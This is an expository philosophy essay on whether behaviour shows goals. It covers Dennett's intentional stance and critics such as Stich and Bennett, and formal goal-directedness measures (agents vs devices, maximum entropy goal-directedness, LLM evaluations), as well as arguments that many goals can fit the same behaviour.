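Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist. He admired the predictive power of everyday psychology, but he expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better that people would abandon the idea of beliefs, as they have abandoned other theories. Dennett allows that this might happen, but calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. A description of every neuron would predict more, but like the bit map, it would be accurate but too cumbersome to use.

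That reply depends on human limits, and a creature that could calculate without effort might not care how cumbersome a description was. But Dennett's test is only whether a shorter description exists, and one would exist for that creature too. He declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism. In the terms used here, he is a realist about the patterns, but he thinks the choice between patterns depends partly on the observer.

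### Irrational people

When we take the intentional stance, we assume that the system is rational, but people often are not. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. Desires can be irrational too. Smith is allergic to chocolate and knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout, buys it and eats it. If we may ascribe only the desires that a system ought to have, we cannot say that Smith wanted the chocolate.

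Dennett sometimes answers that when people are irrational enough we give up the intentional stance, as we may do with the insane. Stich thinks this is true only of failures we cannot imagine in ourselves. He describes Oscar, a safety engineer whose data implied that the factory was about to explode, but only by way of a theorem that nobody had yet proved. We have no trouble saying what Oscar believed and what he had failed to work out. Otto saw the red light flash and had memorised the instruction to evacuate when it did, but says it just never occurred to him to give the order. We start looking for a hidden motive in Otto's case. Stich concludes that we measure other people against ourselves and not against an ideal of reason.

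Evolution need not have made us rational. An animal that gets ill once after eating a berry, and then avoids everything similar, may have many false beliefs about food but will still do very well if there is plenty else to eat.

Dennett's other answer is to start from the ideal of perfect rationality and allow for particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich prefers this answer, though he sees no need for the ideal. The bar-code frames suggest why this disagreement may not matter much for the reality of goals. If the boy's mistakes are scattered, they are exceptions to a good rule, like dot 57. If he always forgets to carry the one, his mistakes have a pattern of their own, and a description that includes the pattern will be shorter than one that lists each mistake. In that case Stich is right that perfect rationality is not the best description of the boy, but the better description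 still includes his goal of giving the right change.

Another of Stich's objections is harder to meet. Suppose someone you know turns out to be a flesh-and-blood puppet controlled remotely by Martians. You could predict his behaviour from the intentional stance as well as before, but you would no longer think that he believed or wanted anything. Stich points out that Dennett himself said such a discovery would upset our view of who has beliefs, which it should not do if successful prediction were enough. The puppet's movements would still form a real pattern, but the goals behind it would presumably belong to the Martians. A test for patterns in behaviour may therefore detect a goal without identifying whose it is, as with the ant that climbs a blade of grass for the benefit of its fluke.

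### What a single mechanism leaves out

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with much of this but objects to how freely Dennett ascribes goals. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room at 65 degrees Fahrenheit and thinks that closing the switch will help. Bennett replies that ascribing wants is legitimate only when it brings together cases that a mechanistic description leaves separate. He calls this the unity condition.

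Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one link between a stimulus and a movement accounts for everything it does, so saying that it wants food explains nothing more. Another animal might run after one meal, swim after another and climb for a third, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. These cases share no single stimulus or movement, but in each one the animal can get food and does something likely to get it. An observer who knew only the chemistry of each episode would have no reason to group them together, or to predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*.

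On this view a thermostat has no wants, because its one mechanism accounts for everything it does. Bennett is asking whether the goal unifies the behaviour of a single device, so a defender of Dennett would not answer him by pointing out that the same goal description also fits a thermostat with an electronic sensor. Bennett admits that the condition is a matter of degree, and he doesn't confine it to animals. It also leaves less to the observer than the word "stance" suggests, since we can find out whether one simple mechanism covers all the cases. Bennett thinks that Dennett often relies on the condition without stating it. For example, Dennett accepts that a much simpler mechanical explanation, once confirmed, counts against an elaborate account of what an animal believes.

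Philosophers have recently asked similar questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the view that these programs are like photocopiers, which pass on information but cannot create new content. They argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human writing behind it. It is harder to explain on this view how a program could use a new name to refer to a new thing. This would be easier to explain if the program had beliefs and intentions. An interpretationist, who holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well, can say that the program does have them.

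In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both the program's internal workings and its dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions that several philosophical theories set for having representations. Bennett's condition raises a separate question, whether the mechanism already explains what the goal is meant to explain. A language model produces helpful and unhelpful answers by the same kind of calculation, so we can't tell from the calculation alone what the helpful ones have in common. If "it wants to help" lets us predict how the program will respond to a new kind of request, we have more reason to describe the program as having a goal than we have for a thermostat.

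### Whether compression is enough

A frame can have a shorter description by luck, so having one may seem too weak a test of what is real. But large savings are rarely luck, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible frames. In any fixed coding scheme, fewer than one in a thousand possible 900-dot frames can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the bit map. Even at 25% noise, bar code saves about 170 bits, which would almost never happen by chance.

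A more serious difficulty is that a description can fit past events without helping us predict future ones. If a fair coin happens to alternate between heads and tails for twenty tosses, "heads then tails, ten times" is a short and accurate record, but it doesn't help predict the twenty-first toss. Bennett therefore requires that a generalisation about wants be projectible, meaning that some reliable link lets us extend it to new cases. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb for its food, and the next meal is underground. We can expect it to dig if its ancestors survived because they had a set of mechanisms that got them fed, or if it can learn from experience which movements bring food. Otherwise, its past successes might be a coincidence. Dennett's bettors have to predict the next dot, so in practice he asks for more than compression, but his definition of a real pattern requires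 only compression.

A pattern can be real without involving a goal. A few numbers that describe the orbit of Mars can replace centuries of observations and predict where the planet will be next year, but nobody thinks Mars has the goal of orbiting the sun. To find out whether a system's behaviour has the pattern of a goal, we need to know whether a description that mentions the goal does better than the best description that leaves it out, and by how much.

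## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to quantify this comparison by calculating how probable each description makes a system's recorded behaviour. Some descriptions state the behaviour directly, while others state a goal and derive the behaviour from it. Both kinds must end in the same form to be comparable.

That form is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A cat's policy might be to run to the kitchen with probability 0.9 when it hears a tin opener, and to stay on the sofa with probability 0.1. The policy doesn't explain why the cat runs. A utility function scores the outcomes, say 1 for a full bowl and 0 for an empty one. To turn this into a policy, the modeller also has to know what each action leads to and assume something about how reliably the cat picks the best one. But if the family starts feeding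 the cat in the garage, the old policy still predicts a run to the kitchen, while the utility function predicts a run to the garage once the cat has learned about the change.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's physical and intentional stances and ignore the design stance. They call a system a device when they describe it by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so they ask which description makes more sense of its behaviour. Newton's laws explain a falling stone more simply than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave open why the stone wants to get there along a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The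 Go-playing program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well by responding to the board position without searching ahead. The network's mechanical description is mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so on this approach a system can count as an agent even if nothing in it plans.

An observer rarely knows in advance which device or which goal to consider, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates. Each device model *d* gets a weight *w_d*, which expresses how plausible it was before anyone watched the system, and the weights add up to 1. Each utility function *u* gets a weight *w_u* in the same way. The probability of the observed actions is then

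M_d = Σ *w_d* × (probability of the actions if the system is device *d*)

M_g = Σ *w_u* × (probability of the actions if the system is pursuing *u*)

If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

For example, if the actions have probability 0.03 under the goal-seeking models and 0.01 under the device models, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75. Psychologists have used a similar calculation, inverse planning, to model how people work out which goal someone has. Orseau and colleagues use their calculation to ask whether to describe the system by a goal at all.

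The experimenters tested the method in a gridworld, a map of square cells on which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's moves themselves, so it had no hidden goal for the method to discover. A device could respond only to the contents of the cell ahead and the direction of its last move. The cell ahead can hold a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of four colours, so there are 24 situations and nearly 300 trillion ways to assign a move to each. The device mixture gives every move a probability of one in four the first time a situation arises, then updates the probabilities based on the triangle's moves in that situation. After *N* visits to a situation, a move that the triangle has made *n* times there has probability (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 4).

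The agent mixture had only four goals, one for each balloon. Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves from every cell and assumed that the triangle would make one of them with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They then averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1, because the triangle's error rate is not known in advance.

Suppose the triangle moves right ten times through empty cells, and each time that is the single best move towards the red balloon. Random guessing would give this sequence a probability of about one in a million. The agent mixture gives it at least 1 in 44, because the red balloon goal gives it 1 in 11 and is one of four equally likely goals. The device mixture gives it 1 in 286, because a single habit, "if the cell ahead is empty, keep going", accounts for all ten moves. The agent mixture's probability is about six or seven times higher, which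 is weak evidence for a goal. Stronger evidence would require the triangle to change direction where its habits don't predict a turn.

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods. If a description assigns probability *p* to the observed moves, its score is −ln *p*, so a lower score means a better prediction. Dividing the score by 0.69 converts it to bits, the unit of description length.

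| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The odds are therefore e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, and mentioning the goal saves about ten bits. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds for the agent description are even higher, nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which makes up for the detour.

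A high probability for one description does not mean that it fits a pattern in the triangle's movement, because one of the two has to come out ahead even when both predict badly. In the random walk, the device description is favoured by about 12 to 1, which gives the triangle a 92% probability of being a device. Yet giving each direction one chance in four would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is better than either description.

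In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one instead. No single goal explains that route, and with a fixed goal the agent description scored worse than the device description, 92.14 against 64.49, which gives odds of about a trillion to one against a goal. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so that changes become less likely over time. The agent score for the same route dropped to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of a goal. When the goal never changes, allowing for changes adds little to the score, at most ln 101 ≈ 4.6 over 100 steps. The changes have to be rare, because if the triangle could take up a new goal at every step, some sequence of goals would fit almost any route.

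### The cost of calculation

The devices in the gridworld could see only one cell ahead. Orseau and colleagues also consider the widest class they can define, which includes any device that a computer program could imitate. They follow the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler programs count for more.

Some of these programs are general planners, which take any utility function and work out the best action in each situation. Anyone who can describe an agent by its utility function can therefore also describe it as a device, by writing out the planner followed by the utility function. If we don't count computing time, the device description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, say 5,000 bits, whatever the goal is and however long the observer watches.

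The device's program still contains the utility function, and without it the program could not predict what the agent would do. So the argument does not show that a description without a goal can do almost as well. It does undermine the distinction between the two kinds of description, since an observer with unlimited computing power could place the same goal in either one.

Real observers have limited time for calculation. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation would be short, but it would take far too long to make its first move. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a "speed prior", which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. This greatly weakens the argument about planners, but it may make everything start to look like an agent, because device programs are now penalised for the time they spend planning, while agent descriptions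 are not penalised for the time needed to work out their best actions. To correct for this, they suggest giving a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, which doubles its penalty in bits.

No fact about the system makes two the right factor. Orseau and colleagues also mention a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. What the observer can calculate therefore partly determines how much mentioning a goal shortens a description. Dennett's reply to Churchland also relied on limits to what an observer can calculate.

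### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions based on a goal with pure chance rather than with those based on a rival device. Under MEG, a system's decisions are goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict them well by assuming they optimise it.

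The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be to the left or to the right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The utility function does not determine how good the mouse is at getting cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice, the probability of each action under such a policy is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β measures how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action.

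The score of the mouse's actual policy π is

MEG(π) = max over *q* of E_π[ Σ ( ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q* ranges over the policies just described, *n* is the number of available actions, the sum covers all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does. In words, you find the cheese-seeking policy that best predicts the mouse, then measure how much better it predicts than random guessing does.

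For this mouse, the best *q* goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so β = ln 2. The average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess always gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that runs at random scores 0.

In bits, the scores are 0.28 for the first mouse and 1 for the perfect one. The calculation is the same as for Dennett's dots, where a bar-code frame with 20% noise would also save 0.28 bits per dot. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. An observer would have to watch the perfect mouse about ten times, and the first mouse about 36 times, to reach the same odds as in the trip to the magenta balloon, 940 to 1.

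MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties. One is that multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. Under a simpler method that fixes β at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese seems more goal-directed if the cheese is worth 2 than if it is worth 1.

The score ranges from 0, which a random policy gets, to the sum of ln *n* over all the decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 13.9 for ten choices among four, so a larger problem can provide more evidence.

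Finally, a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. A cockerel that crows before every sunrise is not goal-directed towards making the sun rise, because the sun would rise anyway.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. This follows from the rule about multiplication, since multiplying the utility function by −1 turns a liking for cheese into a dislike. MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, not how much the mouse wants cheese, and a mouse that avoids cheese every time is clearly not running at random. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, but they leave it unsigned for simplicity.

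They also prove a less obvious result about means and ends. Suppose that a student's studying affects her place at university only through her exam mark. If we consider every possible utility function over marks or places, her studying must score at least as high for the mark as for the place. The measure therefore cannot show that she wants the mark only for the sake of the place, even if that is what she would tell you.

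Nor can MEG distinguish between a mouse that lacks interest and one that lacks ability. The 0.8 mouse may not care much about cheese, or may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by dividing what a system achieves by what it could achieve:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its abilities − random performance)

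If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time averages 0.6, and a random mouse averages 0. The score is the mouse's average divided by the best average it could have achieved. If our mouse could have found the cheese every time, its best possible average is 1, so it scores 0.6/1 = 0.6. If its nose is right only 80% of the time, its best possible average is 0.6, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. A mouse that could always find the cheese but always avoids it scores −1.

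The new difficulty is finding out what a system can do. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. They separately tested how well the models could estimate a height. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, did not use their full abilities, and often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task.

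### What the modeller decides beforehand

To use any of these measures, we must first decide what counts as the system and what counts as its surroundings. Orseau and colleagues openly assume "a clearly identified system", and MacDermott and colleagues choose which variable in their model to treat as a decision. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is often more than one reasonable boundary. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The choice of boundary also affects whose goal we find, as with the infected ant and its fluke.

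The modeller also chooses what to compare the goal with, and this choice can make the two main measures give very different results. Suppose someone releases a marble on the left or right side of a bowl. The definition of MEG allows a modeller to treat the direction in which it rolls as a decision. "It is trying to reach the bottom" predicts that direction every time, so the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat would do just as well. These scores are high because MEG compares the goal with pure chance, and almost any regular behaviour is easier to predict than a coin toss. A comparison with devices is more demanding, since "it rolls downhill" predicts the marble equally well. That is closer to comparing the goal with the best description that leaves it out, but the devices in the gridworld were a weak choice too. A device that could keep track of its position might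 have predicted the trip to the magenta balloon much better.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, score a policy by how much more likely it is to come from a goal-directed process than from a rival process, so the score depends on the choice of rival. In one version, the goal-directed process draws a reward at random and finds a nearly optimal policy for it, while the rival picks any policy at random. In another version, the goal-directed process uses rewards confined to a few states, and the rival uses rewards spread over all of them. A policy that collects small rewards everywhere should score well in the first version but badly in the second.

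Even with a fixed rival, a score applies only to the situations the system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different situations. A thermostat would get the highest score until someone held a candle under it. An observer needs to put the system in new situations to test a goal properly, as Bennett's demand for projectible generalisations also implies.

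The result also depends on which candidate goals are on the list. When the triangle turned at every wall, one might have said that it wanted to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons. The device description predicted its behaviour better than those four goals did, but nobody tested it against the goal of avoiding walls. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a short list can miss. A language model had to find its way to a goal square on a grid that also contained a key with nothing to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who considered only the goal square would treat those moves as noise, though they seem to follow a pattern.

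Lengthening the list of candidate goals can make a high score too easy to get. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to an unknown goal by taking the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves, so enlarging the class can raise the score but never lower it. If the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing only goals about other things, such as where the system ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025) conclude from problems of this kind that no such measure can be objective.

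One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments shows that an observer with a reasonable list of candidate goals can still pick one that didn't produce the behaviour. They used a gridworld with a cliff along the top edge and a reward in the far corner, and calculated the best policy for reaching the reward. When only one square carried the reward, the policy scored 37.8 for that goal. When they extended the reward to four squares, the new best policy scored only 18.9, because many more policies do well when the target is large. But when they searched for the best-fitting goal, the score hardly changed, from 34.3 with one square to 35.4 with four. The policy for four squares always went to the nearest of them, so "reach the nearest squares" predicted its moves much better than "reach any of the four", the goal they had used to calculate it.

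## Why many different goals fit the same behaviour

Two quite different goals can predict the same behaviour equally well, and then scoring their predictions won't distinguish them. Dennett discussed a case like this in *Real Patterns*.

### Two accounts of Ella

Brown and Jones, the men who bet on dots, now bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Each has his own account of what she believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but only Brown's leads him to expect that she will kill herself.

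Suppose each man has made 100 predictions. They agreed on 86 and were right about 80 of those. They disagreed on the other 14, and each was right about seven. Each has therefore been right 87 times, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve his account. Dennett concludes that Ella's behaviour contains two equally real patterns, and that no deeper fact makes one of them her real beliefs and desires.

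If Ella does kill herself, it will seem that Brown understood her better. Dennett replies that Jones may treat this as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. He admits that a close look at her last few seconds would have favoured Brown, but anyone who looked that closely would no longer be predicting her from her beliefs and desires. He also thinks some accounts are wrong. An interpreter who has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then invent a reason for that, should give up.

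Dennett's scoring counts a mistake about a death the same as a mistake about a dinner. Ella's friends would not weigh them equally, and they would prefer Brown's account. This supports Dennett's view that the choice between the two accounts depends partly on what the observer cares about.

Davidson's comparison with the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales makes this kind of rivalry look harmless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes one of his cases, in which a woman calls emeralds "blue". You can suppose that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Either account works if you apply it consistently, because the difference in what she means makes up for the difference in what she believes. Davidson concluded that there are facts about her, which can be stated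 in several ways.

Temperature scales come with a conversion rule, F = 1.8C + 32, so no thermometer reading can fit one scale and contradict the other. The two accounts of the emeralds also lead you to expect the same words from the woman. But Brown and Jones expect different things from Ella, so no rule can convert one account into the other, and Davidson's comparison does not apply to her. It is less clear that anyone like Ella exists, because Dennett stipulates that neither man can learn from his mistakes and gives no actual case in which two interpreters' predictions remained equally successful permanently.

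Goals and beliefs can offset each other, as meanings and beliefs can. A man who turns left at a crossroads may want to get to the station and think it is on the left, or he may want to avoid the station and think it is on the right.

### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, work out how far this freedom goes. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs and looks for a goal and a set of beliefs that would make those responses optimal. The beliefs are represented by an imaginary environment, which need not resemble the real one. At each step, this environment sends the system a signal and may also register a success, which the system cannot see. The goal is to make at least one success as likely as possible. The theorist may attribute that goal and those beliefs to the system if no other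 behaviour would make success more likely.

The first result is that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we can interpret a stone on a beach as having the goal that the tide comes in. The tide will come in whatever the stone does, so no other behaviour would achieve the goal better. The same goal fits a mouse, a thermostat or a person equally well, so it doesn't help us predict what any of them will do.

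A more informative interpretation would leave the system only one best way to behave. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never acts at random. The theorist can suppose that the system believes any departure from its actual behaviour would remove every chance of success. For example, the thermostat might want the house to survive the winter, and believe that a bomb will go off unless the switch closes at exactly 19 degrees and opens at exactly 21. Although only the thermostat's actual behaviour is best under this interpretation, other interpretations fit that behaviour equally well, such as one with a flood instead of a bomb.

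MacDermott and colleagues ban goals about a system's own actions, but this goal is about the house, so their ban would not exclude it. The ban works because they fix the environment in advance, and it fails once the theorist can also choose which beliefs to attribute to the system.

Random behaviour is different because it can never be the only best option. Suppose that turning left succeeds 60% of the time and turning right 40%. A system that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds 50% of the time, and would do better by always turning left. If both turns succeed equally often, tossing a coin is only as good as always turning the same way.

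This no longer holds if the system has a poor memory. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), includes a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. In a simple form, a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next to get home, but the junctions look identical and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns, or always goes straight on, he never gets home. If he turns with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. This is highest when *p* is 1/2, which gives him a one in four chance of getting home.

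The framework also shows why it is hard to infer beliefs from behaviour. Suppose a woman posts a job application and posts another copy the next day. She may think the first got lost, or she may think it has a 90% chance of having arrived, but that the second copy matters only if it has not. An observer who saw only the second envelope could not tell which she believed. In general, a system that needs just one success should act as if it has not had one yet, even when it probably has.

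McGregor and colleagues see it as a strength that their framework allows so many interpretations, because they think we choose whether to take the intentional stance and how to take it. But they admit that the framework cannot rank the interpretations, and they doubt that it would often help to explain a real agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does. Their results defeat the proposal that a system has a goal if some goal would make its behaviour optimal, because everything would then have a goal, but they don't defeat the proposal that a system has a goal if mentioning the goal shortens the description of its behaviour. Mentioning the tide doesn't shorten a description of the stone, and the story about the bomb doesn't shorten a description of the switch, because it has to repeat the switch's whole rule.

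### Liking cheese and hating it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we cannot identify a person's goal by choosing the simplest one that fits, even if shorter descriptions are better. They consider machines that learn what people want by watching them. Because people make mistakes, such a machine must work out both what a person wants, represented as a reward function *R*, and how the person gets from wants to actions, represented as a planner *p* that includes all the person's biases and lapses. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, π = *p*(*R*).

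If the planner can be anything, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function. The surprising part of the argument concerns planners that do use it. For every planner *p* there is a reversed planner −*p*, which treats each reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p* picks the best option, −*p* picks the worst. Now reverse the reward function as well:

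−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The two minus signs cancel out, and the policy stays the same. Here is how this works for a mouse that faces three choices:

| Choice | Rewards under *R* | Rewards under −*R* | What the mouse takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese or nothing | 1 or 0 | −1 or 0 | Cheese |
| Nothing or a shock | 0 or −1 | 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| Cheese or a shock | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | Cheese |

On the first account, the mouse likes cheese, dislikes shocks and takes whatever it likes best. On the second, it hates cheese, loves shocks and always takes what it likes least. Both accounts fit all three choices. They can also fit any further choice. If the mouse takes ham over nothing, for example, we can value ham at 0.5 on the first account and −0.5 on the second.

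Preferring the simpler account does not help much, because the second account is longer by only two minus signs. Suppose these add three bits and each extra bit halves an account's starting weight. The ordinary account is then favoured by 8 to 1, and nothing the mouse does can change those odds. Even this small advantage depends on the coding scheme. In a language whose basic command was "take the lowest", the account of the cheese-hating mouse would be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which a short program can reverse a sign, and they concede that their theorem is false in some contrived languages.

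They also consider describing a person as wanting nothing and simply doing what she does, or as wanting, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing. They show that both descriptions are about as short as any that fit her policy. They conjecture that the account we would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include facts like these. It would also have to specify which choices are irrational, and people disagree about that both between and within cultures.

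This ambiguity matters more if you want to help than if you want to predict. The two accounts of the mouse predict the same behaviour, but being kind to it would mean giving it cheese on one account and taking its cheese away on the other. An online post about the result, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, similarly contrasts Dennett, who ascribes preferences to predict people, with those who ascribe preferences in order to satisfy them.

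One objection is that the same argument would show that physicists don't know whether a brick has positive mass. We could rewrite Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, as −*F* = (−*m*)*a*, so that every mass was negative and every force pointed the other way, and our predictions would stay the same. We would call this the same theory in a perverse notation. The two accounts of the mouse may be related in the same way. If "liking" means only the number that the planner uses, they are as interchangeable as Fahrenheit and Celsius. They are rivals only if liking cheese involves something more, such as how the mouse feels when it eats, and in that case we could use evidence about its feelings to choose between them.

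A similar objection applies to describing a person as wanting to do exactly what she does. This description is short only if we already have a short description of what she does, and the shortest one available may well be that she wants a quiet life and is bad at arithmetic. The trivial goal would then still contain the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that a short description of her actions need not separate what she wants from what she gets wrong, and that we are looking for this separation.

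Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people have no preferences. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One is presumably that mice and people do not usually go out of their way to get what they hate.

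### Reference frames and missing cheese

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on the observer's reference frame, just as the boundary between the system and its surroundings does. Almost anything with an output fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20. A rock can have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who looks at it that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero to everything fits every system, because all actions then do equally well. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later.

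The case that we have to choose a principle for assigning goals is stronger than the case that the choice is arbitrary. Doctors could reasonably set the threshold for a fever at 37.8 or 38 degrees, but a patient at 41 degrees has a fever under any reasonable threshold. Similarly, supposing that a rock wants to convince us it is a rock doesn't help us predict where it will be tomorrow, whereas knowing that a mouse wants cheese lets us predict where it will go when the cheese moves. Any principle that favours goals that help us predict behaviour will distinguish the mouse from the rock. A thermostat is a borderline case, so the choice of principle could decide whether it has a goal.

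Rajcic and Søgaard reach their sceptical conclusion partly by altering the example of the mouse and the cheese. If they remove the cheese, every route is equally useless for getting it, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves the same as one wandering at random. Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives both a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score available, so it does not show that the mouse isn't after cheese. If they instead replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it turns, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole also behaves the same as one moving at random.

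These cases show that a goal may leave no trace in behaviour when nothing the system does can affect whether the goal is met. We can usually get round this limit of the test by changing the situation. If we put the cheese back, or give the mouse a route that avoids the black hole, the two kinds of mouse will behave differently. Even when the cheese is missing, the goal may leave some trace. A man looking for his keys in a house where they aren't will lift the cushions, but he won't lift the same one ten times. His behaviour is easy to predict if we include his belief that the keys are in the house. A measure based only on where the keys really are would leave that belief out.

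A harder problem is how specific to make the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Would cream cheese satisfy it, or the legal rights to the cheese? Would the mouse still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later? We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and the behaviour seen so far will often fit both versions.

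An experimenter can answer some of these questions by offering the mouse cream cheese. Others probably have no answer, because nothing about a mouse determines its attitude to property law. The mouse can still have a goal, just as a hill can exist without an exact boundary between it and the valley. It can be unsettled whether the mouse's goal is cheese in general or cream cheese in particular, even though the goal is clearly not an electric shock.

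Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a modelling framework, not a property of the system itself. They still accept the use of such measures by people who are open about their assumptions. Someone who thinks goals belong to systems could accept most of this, because the fit depends partly on the system, just as how well a key fits a lock depends on the shape of the key.

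### What experiments can rule out

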